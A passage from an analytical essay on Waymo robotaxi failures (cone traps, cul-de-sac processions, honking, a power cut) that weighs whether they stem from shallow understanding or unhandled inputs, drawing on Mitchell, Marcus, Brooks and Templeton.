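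She has an advantage partly because telephone calls arrive slowly, one at a time, and she can question the callers. An app that matches customers with human drivers receives the orders all at once, as Waymo's did, and might send many cars before any driver could report back. Those drivers could give up when they saw the queue, though. The only evidence of what human drivers did is Walz's remark that perhaps three or four "real drivers" came along, laughed and drove around. They may have been answering orders or just passing.

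Human taxi drivers would have had a reason to stop coming to Battleview Drive. They earn nothing without a passenger, so they wouldn't keep visiting a cul-de-sac where nobody wants a ride, especially if they met a dozen colleagues on their way out. A neighbour could also have complained to a driver in person, but the complaint might not have gone beyond that driver, as the case of 15th Avenue shows.

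### Who could have changed the orders

The Waymos on 15th Avenue had drivers behind the wheel, ready to take over in an emergency. According to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*, King said that when neighbours asked the drivers what was going on, they had little to say except that the car was programmed and they were doing their job. The cars kept coming for weeks, even though the drivers had heard that the residents were annoyed and, after one visit, surely knew that the street was a dead end.

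This is the best evidence that a car with a better understanding of the street would not have helped there. It would have had no more information than the person in its driver's seat, and the same instructions. The problem came from whatever chose the destinations and routes, which could have been dispatch, the router or a test plan written by Waymo's staff. A better understanding of the street could have helped only if the car had reported the problem to a system that could change its instructions.

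In Atlanta, dispatch and the router probably both caused the procession, and the planner failed separately when the eight cars got stuck. Better understanding of the scene would have helped the planner, because a car that recognised the sign as a light piece of plastic, and the cars ahead as stuck, could have backed out early or never driven in.

In the prank, the dispatch system accepted orders for more cars at one spot than the street could hold, though its own limit then contained the disruption. A car that detected the prank could have left in under ten minutes, but it would also have abandoned some real customers who were slow to come downstairs, so waiting was a sensible policy.

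A limit on the number of cars would have prevented most of the trouble in Atlanta, but the right limit depends on the place. Fifty empty taxis in an hour are welcome at an airport but a nuisance in a cul-de-sac at breakfast time, so someone who knows the difference has to put it into the software that directs the fleet. The residents of Battleview Drive knew the difference, but they say Waymo did not reply to them until a television station asked.

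## Shallow understanding or unhandled input

The table lists the main failures of driverless cars in service. The last column shows what a human taxi driver could have done in the same situation.

| Case | Trigger | Part that failed | Cause disclosed? | What ended or fixed it | Did it return? | A human driver could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the hood, San Francisco, 2023 | A cone that moves with the car | Planner, probably | No | Someone removed the cone | No fix announced | Got out and removed it |
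| Cones and a Corolla, Denver, 2026 | A car across the path, cones around | Planner, if there was room to leave | No | Not reported | About 30 times | Reversed away, if there was room |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Rows of cones | Recognition, planner or both | Partly | Recall and software updates | Yes, within months | Stayed out of the lane |
| Honking, San Francisco, 2024 | Waymos reversing near Waymos | Horn rule | Yes | Several updates | Twice in a week, then apparently not | Left the horn alone |
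| Circling, Scottsdale, 2024 | Unknown | Router, apparently | No | A request to pull over, then an update | Unknown | Tried another way out |
| Power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | Dark signals across the city | Remote assistance | Yes | Outage information for the cars | Unknown | Treated each junction as a four-way stop |
| Fifty orders, San Francisco, 2025 | A crowd ordering at once | Dispatch | Partly | Waymo suspended rides nearby | Not reported | Radioed the dispatcher |
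| Empty cars, Atlanta, 2026 | Many cars using the same streets | Dispatch and router, probably | No | An unspecified routing change | Unknown | Done little without new orders |

The companies have fully explained only the honking and the power cut. Both explanations describe ordinary design faults, which favours unhandled input over shallow understanding. But a company is probably more willing to explain a simple fault that it has already fixed, so these two cases may not be representative of all eight.

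### The barrier of meaning

In an essay republished by The Next Web (2021), Melanie Mitchell says she thinks a lack of common sense will probably be the major obstacle to the wide use of fully autonomous cars. She points out that people drive over a torn paper bag but swerve round broken glass. They stop for a dog but drive on into a flock of pigeons, because they know the birds will fly off. They may drive through a pile of snow but steer round a snowman. The right response depends on what the object is and what it is likely to do, not only on its size and shape.

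In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) argues that AI systems do not yet have a humanlike understanding of the concepts people try to teach them, while people actually understand the situations they encounter. She calls this divide the "barrier of meaning", a phrase she borrows from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, puts more emphasis on the number of odd situations. In his 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, he argues that these "edge cases" often confound machine learning, and that more complicated domains tend to have more of them. He ends by asking whether researchers should turn to new methods for coping with an "endless array of edge cases".

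Both wrote before Waymo described using a vision-language model in its cars, and such a model should usually be able to tell a snowman from a pile of snow. More recently, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who disputes Waymo's account of remote driving, told the New York Times in 2026, in a report carried by The Star, that the technology has trouble recognising when a situation is novel and is then prone to overconfidence. A car will not request help for a problem it has failed to detect.

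The same report describes what happened to Rose Peterson on 4 July 2026. Her Waymo had stopped at an intersection in San Francisco when a man ran into the road, put down a firework and lit it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded and kept going until it stalled at another intersection. A human driver would have known what the man was doing and waited. Nobody has published what the car detected, so it may have missed a small object close to the bumper, or detected it and classed it as harmless.

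These views can support a much larger conclusion, that driving everywhere needs general intelligence, meaning the ability to understand and learn about any subject as people do. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Public roads produce an open-ended variety of situations, so rules, training and simulation will always leave some out.
2. A system that responds to surface cues copes with a new situation only if it looks enough like one it was prepared for.
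3. Such a system will therefore keep failing in situations that people handle at first sight.
4. People handle them by understanding what things are, what they are for and what others intend, and nothing less would do the job.
5. That understanding draws on knowledge of the whole of life, so a system that had it would be generally intelligent.
6. Driving everywhere therefore needs general intelligence.

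Mitchell and Marcus mainly support the first three steps. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT, comes closer to supporting the conclusion in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017). He suspected that people would end up wanting cars "as intelligent as a human" to handle every edge case appropriately. One of his readers replied more bluntly that driving is an activity for artificial general intelligence.

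### The case for ordinary faults

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars on his site 4brad, treats odd failures as faults that engineers will find and repair. *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* (2021) describes a ride in Chandler, Arizona, where workers had coned off the right lane. The car stalled for minutes at a time. A remote operator gave it wrong instructions, and it stalled again in the middle of the cones. Waymo sent a rescue team, but the rescue was cancelled whenever the car began to move, and twice the car drove off just as the rescue driver arrived.

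Templeton was surprised that the cones had confused the car, since their layout was not unusual, but he expected rare mistakes of this kind. He thought it was worse that the car and its support staff handled the mistake so badly. He recommended keeping the car still when rescuers are close and not calling them off until the problem is fully solved. He would also have let the passenger help, because the passenger could see which lane was closed. These changes would have shortened the incident without improving the car's understanding of cones.

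He also said that Waymo had probably driven about 8 million miles in its Chandler project by then. Even 16 such events would be one every 500,000 miles, which he compared to the rate at which human drivers have crashes that involve the police.

A reader called Brad, evidently Templeton, made the general argument in the comments on Brooks's 2017 essay. He thought Brooks had made the common error of concluding that a problem would take decades to solve because it looked hard after a little reflection. Developers, he said, already knew of nearly everything an observer could think of. They would put each strange event into a simulator, generate a thousand variants and test every new version of the software on all of them. A person at a control centre would deal with whatever was left. New problems might keep the failure rate from reaching zero, but human drivers also fail in strange situations,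 "and we deploy them". The rate only had to become low enough for the cars to be useful.

Waymo now describes a similar process. It can create a new simulation from a recorded scene by typing a description of different weather or a different time of day. The simulated traffic also reacts to the car. In a plain replay, other vehicles would carry on as before even if the car swerved in front of them, so engineers couldn't see how people might respond. A separate AI system, the Critic, searches for poor driving in simulation and on the road. Engineers use what it finds to retrain the models, then test the new version in simulation before release.

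Waymo concedes that it can't find every edge case on the road, which is one reason it simulates them. It also warns that simulations may miss novel situations that only real driverless trips reveal. This is close to the first premise of the argument for general intelligence, but Waymo concludes instead that it needs more driverless miles.

When a reporter asked whether driverless cars could cope with a pedestrian on a pogo stick, Andrew Ng, who founded the self-driving company Drive.AI, said many teams could handle one on a crossing. But he said developers should work with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for the pogo stick problem. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* (2018), Brooks argued that if this worked, the government could end drunk driving today by asking everyone to obey the law. Such a request would do even less to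 stop people who put cones on robotaxis, because they intend to obstruct the cars.

### What Brooks predicted in 2017

Brooks suggested in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars* (2017) that people might bully the cars by pretending to step off the kerb, which they don't do to human drivers because there would be repercussions. In his essay on edge cases, he asked whether residents could fool the cars by putting up fake signs to protect their parking spaces. He warned that empty cars honking too much would annoy the neighbours, and imagined "hordes of empty cars" piling up at a blocked junction.

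Variants of all these things have happened except, as far as public reports show, a successful trick with parking signs. In 2024, driverless cars woke the neighbours by honking at one another, rather than at the texting drivers Brooks had in mind. On Battleview Drive, eight Waymos got stuck behind a plastic children's sign.

These forecasts suggest that the failures were foreseeable. Brooks anticipated them largely by thinking about the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But engineers can foresee a situation and still not handle it, because they think it is rare or have more urgent work. Brad's claim that developers already knew about such situations makes it seem more likely that the later failures happened because developers had other priorities or because the known problems were hard to fix.

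The feigned step exploits both a car's shallow understanding and its design to avoid hitting anyone. Crosswalk chicken, which 4brad's *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* also predicts, exploits the same design.

A driverless car could understand the blocked junction perfectly and still wait there if its designers had forbidden it to break the law. Brooks had driven to the end of a one-way street and found construction and a "No Entry" sign to his right, the only way he could legally turn. He got out by driving the wrong way down a one-way street.

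Gestures are better evidence of shallow understanding. Brooks thought a car would have to judge whether a person waving at it had authority, was being polite or meant harm. For example, a police officer has the authority to direct a car onto the pavement, but a delivery driver who wants it to stop honking does not. Later research on written commands found the same weakness in models that can read a sign but give too little weight to who is holding it.

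Brooks was less accurate on timing. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary points before 2032. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, acknowledges that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years early. He does not fully count it, because people still help the cars remotely and passengers have less choice of where to stop than with a human driver. The mischief he foresaw has evidently not kept the cars off the streets. Even when he predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* that self-driving cars would be "pariahs", he was confident that they would eventually arrive.

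In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks regards the trouble during the power cut as a common sort of engineering failure. The cars' requests for confirmation looked to him like a debugging feature that Waymo had kept after the fleet grew too large for its staff.

Brooks attributes the other failure, which he saw himself in November 2025, to a lack of understanding. A FedEx truck stood facing uphill outside his house on a steep, narrow street, and its driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed up, but it tried again within a minute, and then a third time. It eventually turned round and drove away uphill. He thought a remote worker had probably told it to. In his view, any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill and would have turned round.

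### The driver who cannot leave the seat

Comparisons with "any human driver" can be unfair because they may give the human options that the car doesn't have. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, roughly what someone can do in good conditions, from performance, what they actually do when other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of a person who can read but may fail to read a page because their view is obstructed.

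The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in "Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons" (2020). According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that people and machines may get different results because of how they take a test, not because of what they can do. He proposes comparing them under equal constraints.

For a robotaxi, this means the human driver must stay in her seat, like the taxi driver with the jammed door on Steiner Street. She must also obey every traffic law and go wherever dispatch sends her. Several differences in the table then shrink or disappear. In Denver, she could escape only if she had room and permission to drive over cones. On Battleview Drive, she would turn around in the cul-de-sac and leave, as the cars did.

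People have worked under some of these constraints. The drivers on board the Waymos that kept visiting 15th Avenue did not end the visits either. Remote staff see the street only through the car's cameras, and in Chandler one of them gave the wrong instructions. Templeton suspected that the operator had not seen the cones at the earlier intersection, where it was clear which lane was closed. A human with full common sense also failed when given a poor view and no history, which suggests that missing information can explain some of what looks like missing understanding.

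Three failures are still hard to excuse this way. The cars on the freeways could have stayed out of the closed lanes without anyone getting out. Peterson's car only had to stay where it was. The Waymo on Brooks's street could turn round, and finally did. Each car went ahead when it should have held back, so designed caution doesn't explain these failures either. The evidence on the third is a little weaker because the truck may have hidden its driver and part of the load from a car coming downhill. A human driver might also have made the first attempt, but probably not the second, when a man was walking towards the windscreen.

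A test with equal constraints should also take away the car's advantages, such as lidar and a view in every direction, or give them to the human. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that the human and the car may be doing different tasks even when the test looks identical. For example, engineers can train software to tell pedestrians from street signs without teaching it what the signs say, but a human driver can't set that knowledge aside while looking for pedestrians.

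People also respond to objects that pose no danger. In Quebec, a police department placed a wrecked car beside the road as a safety campaign and measured passing traffic by radar. *Evaluation of a Road Safety Awareness Campaign Deployed along the Roadside* reports that drivers slowed by 0.637 km/h in a 70 km/h zone and by 0.269 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, both less than 1% of the limit. After the exposure, speeds fell by a further 1.255 km/h, so something other than the sight of the wreck may have affected them.

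This is a weak example of people being fooled. The drivers may have understood that the wreck was meant to remind them to be careful, and none of them stopped permanently. The example shows that a harmless object can change how people drive, but not that people are as easy to trap as robotaxis.

Human drivers also make simple mistakes around stationary objects. Underscore SF's *Recent Waymo Prank, Slew of Human-Like Errors Show Cracks in Self-Driving Future* describes a Waymo that had parked partly across a garage exit in October 2025. A Lexus driver apparently came out of the garage and hit it. A human driver might have moved the Waymo out of the way, but the Lexus driver could have avoided the collision just by stopping.

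### Which premises hold up

The first premise, that roads produce an open-ended variety of situations, is probably true, but many of the failures are poor examples of it. Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told the New York Times that some edge cases for autonomous vehicles are not edge cases for transportation. Big cities regularly hold festivals and marathons. *As AI enters the real world, it's going to crash* (Sullivan, 2026) similarly calls the freeway closures a ridiculous engineering failure because construction is common. If cars fail in common situations, the variety of the road can't be the main reason they fail.

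The fourth premise generalizes too quickly from how people solve a problem to how anything must solve it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against this inference in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. In one case study, they found that feedback mechanisms, even if sufficient, might not be necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. They also show that human bias can affect how researchers interpret a machine's results.

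Likewise, a driverless car can use a lap counter or a check for other Waymos in place of understanding in a particular case. But each substitute handles only the problem it was built for, so a defender of the fourth premise can reply that someone with understanding has to keep supplying new ones.

That person could be a remote worker. If so, driving everywhere might need human understanding somewhere in the system but not in the car. Brooks objects that this is not what companies promised when they spoke of self-driving. He also expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business can make a profit. These objections are serious, but neither shows that the car itself must be generally intelligent.

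The fifth premise is the weakest. A car may need to know a great deal about roads and the people who use them without understanding law, cooking or grief. Mitchell's snowman is a reason to think the boundary is hard to draw, since recognising why people avoid hitting it takes knowledge from outside driving. But a car can avoid the snowman without that knowledge by steering round every large pile of snow, though it would make some needless detours.

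Vision-language models have learned about far more than roads, but Waymo finds that they don't have enough spatial awareness to drive on their own. Some of Waymo's rivals say their newer systems reason like humans, and Axios concludes that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster path to self-driving than Waymo's.

### Observations that would separate the readings

If a failure comes from a missing response, a good fix should also work on variants that the engineers did not try. Suppose they fix how the car handles closed lanes using 100 arrangements of cones, then test it on 100 arrangements of other kinds. Success in 99 of the first set and 97 of the second would suggest that the car had learned something general about closures, while a drop from 99 to 60 would suggest that it had mostly learned the arrangements used for the fix.

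The public evidence is mixed, but for cones it leans towards shallow understanding. In 2021 Templeton was sure that Waymo would add the Chandler closure to its simulator and test every variation from then on. Five years later, freeway closures defeated Waymo's cars, and did so again after a recall. Freeways differ from city streets, so the first freeway failures are not a clean test of the earlier repair, but the second round is close to a clean test. The honking also moved when Waymo first tried to fix it, though the last repair seems to have held.

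Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. If accurate, this is evidence that the software generalises, but it concerns driving in general rather than these failures. Waymo could run a stricter test by simulating variants of these failures. Outsiders would have to supply the variants, because engineers can only generate the ones they think of, and a repair may cover only those. Waymo acknowledges a related danger, that without a good Critic its driving system risks "grading its own homework".

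It also helps to know whether the car identified an object correctly but responded to it badly. Chandler is the best documented case. In the comments under his post, 4brad's Templeton maintained that the car had placed every cone correctly, detected that it could not interpret them, and asked for advice. If he was right, object recognition had worked, but two explanations remain. The car may have had no response for the situation, or it may have located each cone without being able to interpret what a row of them means.

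A more revealing test would keep the objects the same and change their meaning. Engineers could show the car 20 cones in a line along a lane, then the same 20 stacked beside a parked truck, then scattered by the wind. A car that understood closures should respond differently to each, even the first time. No company has published such a test. It would also be useful to know how often the cars request help before a failure. The Chandler car did, which fits poorly with Koopman's claim about overconfidence. The car that sped up in a closed freeway lane with Elliot Slade aboard fits it better. Slade said that nobody answered his call for support until the car had left the highway.

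The last thing to check is whether errors per mile fall as the fleet grows. According to The Star, Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 in the summer of 2026, and its edge cases appeared to be accumulating. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said their rate was decreasing as the company expanded, but The Star gives no figure. Waymo does report 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure matters more for safety than anything in the table, but it doesn't measure how often a car gets stuck or confused.

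Recalls give a rough measure of how often the software fails. Waymo issued three recalls for software problems in about eight months, compared with three in the previous 22 months. Recalls therefore came nearly three times as often, while the fleet grew more than fivefold, which would fit a falling failure rate per car. But one recall can cover a single event or thirteen, and a larger fleet exposes each fault sooner, so we can't tell from the number of recalls whether the rate fell.

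### An endless list

Even reliable evidence of a falling failure rate would not by itself show which reading is right. Suppose a car fails the first time it meets each kind of rare situation, and engineers then fix that kind permanently. If there are 1,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 10 million miles on average, the expected failure rate after M million miles is 100 × e^(−M/10) per million miles. If there are instead endlessly many kinds, each rarer than the last, one possible distribution gives a rate of 1,000 / (M + 10).

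| Million miles driven | Failures per million miles, 1,000 kinds | Failures per million miles, endless kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 37 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 17 |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 4.8 |

Both rates fall, but only the first soon becomes negligible. With an endless list, the number of failures that reach the news can rise while the rate falls, because more cars are on the road. If each car drives 1,000 miles a week, 700 cars at the 50-million-mile stage would have about 12 failures a week, and 4,000 cars at the 200-million-mile stage would have about 19. Karp's statement and the impression that edge cases are piling up could therefore both be correct.

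A single good ride is weak evidence of which list is right, because it mostly covers common situations. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes a former Tesla developer who had a perfect Waymo ride in about 2014. He thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time".

The length of the list also depends on how much the car understands. A driver who knows what a row of cones is for sees closures on a ramp, a city street and a freeway as one kind of situation, but software that has learned only how particular closures look may treat them as dozens, each needing its own fix. Shallow understanding would therefore keep producing unhandled inputs. An engineer could correctly diagnose each one as a missing response and fix it, and Mitchell could also be right about why they kept coming.

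The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to. In 2017, after two rounds of argument with Brad, Brooks wrote that he was having trouble working out what they disagreed about, since both expected engineers to solve the problems eventually. But Brad expected the cars in difficult neighbourhoods much sooner than Brooks did, and thought that staff, better data connections and changes to the law would handle what the software could not.

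Marcus disagrees more deeply with the developers because he doubts that more of the same methods will shorten the list enough. If he is right, repairs should keep failing on new variants, and the need for human help should stop falling while it is still expensive. If Waymo is right, repairs should get better at handling new variants and the cars should keep needing less help, without a new kind of AI. The companies have records that would show which is happening, but they do not publish them.

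People also disagree about what failure rate is acceptable and who should deal with the failures. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to handle its cars, and Brooks objects that this makes police and firefighters responsible for the cars' shortcomings. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal safety regulator, wrote in July 2026 that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". A stopped robotaxi blocks the fire crew behind it whether the car misunderstood the scene or only lacked a response to it.

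Cities could also reduce the number of situations driverless cars must handle by changing the streets. Brooks expects driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, his old neighbourhood, no earlier than 2035, unless the city bans parking and human drivers there first.
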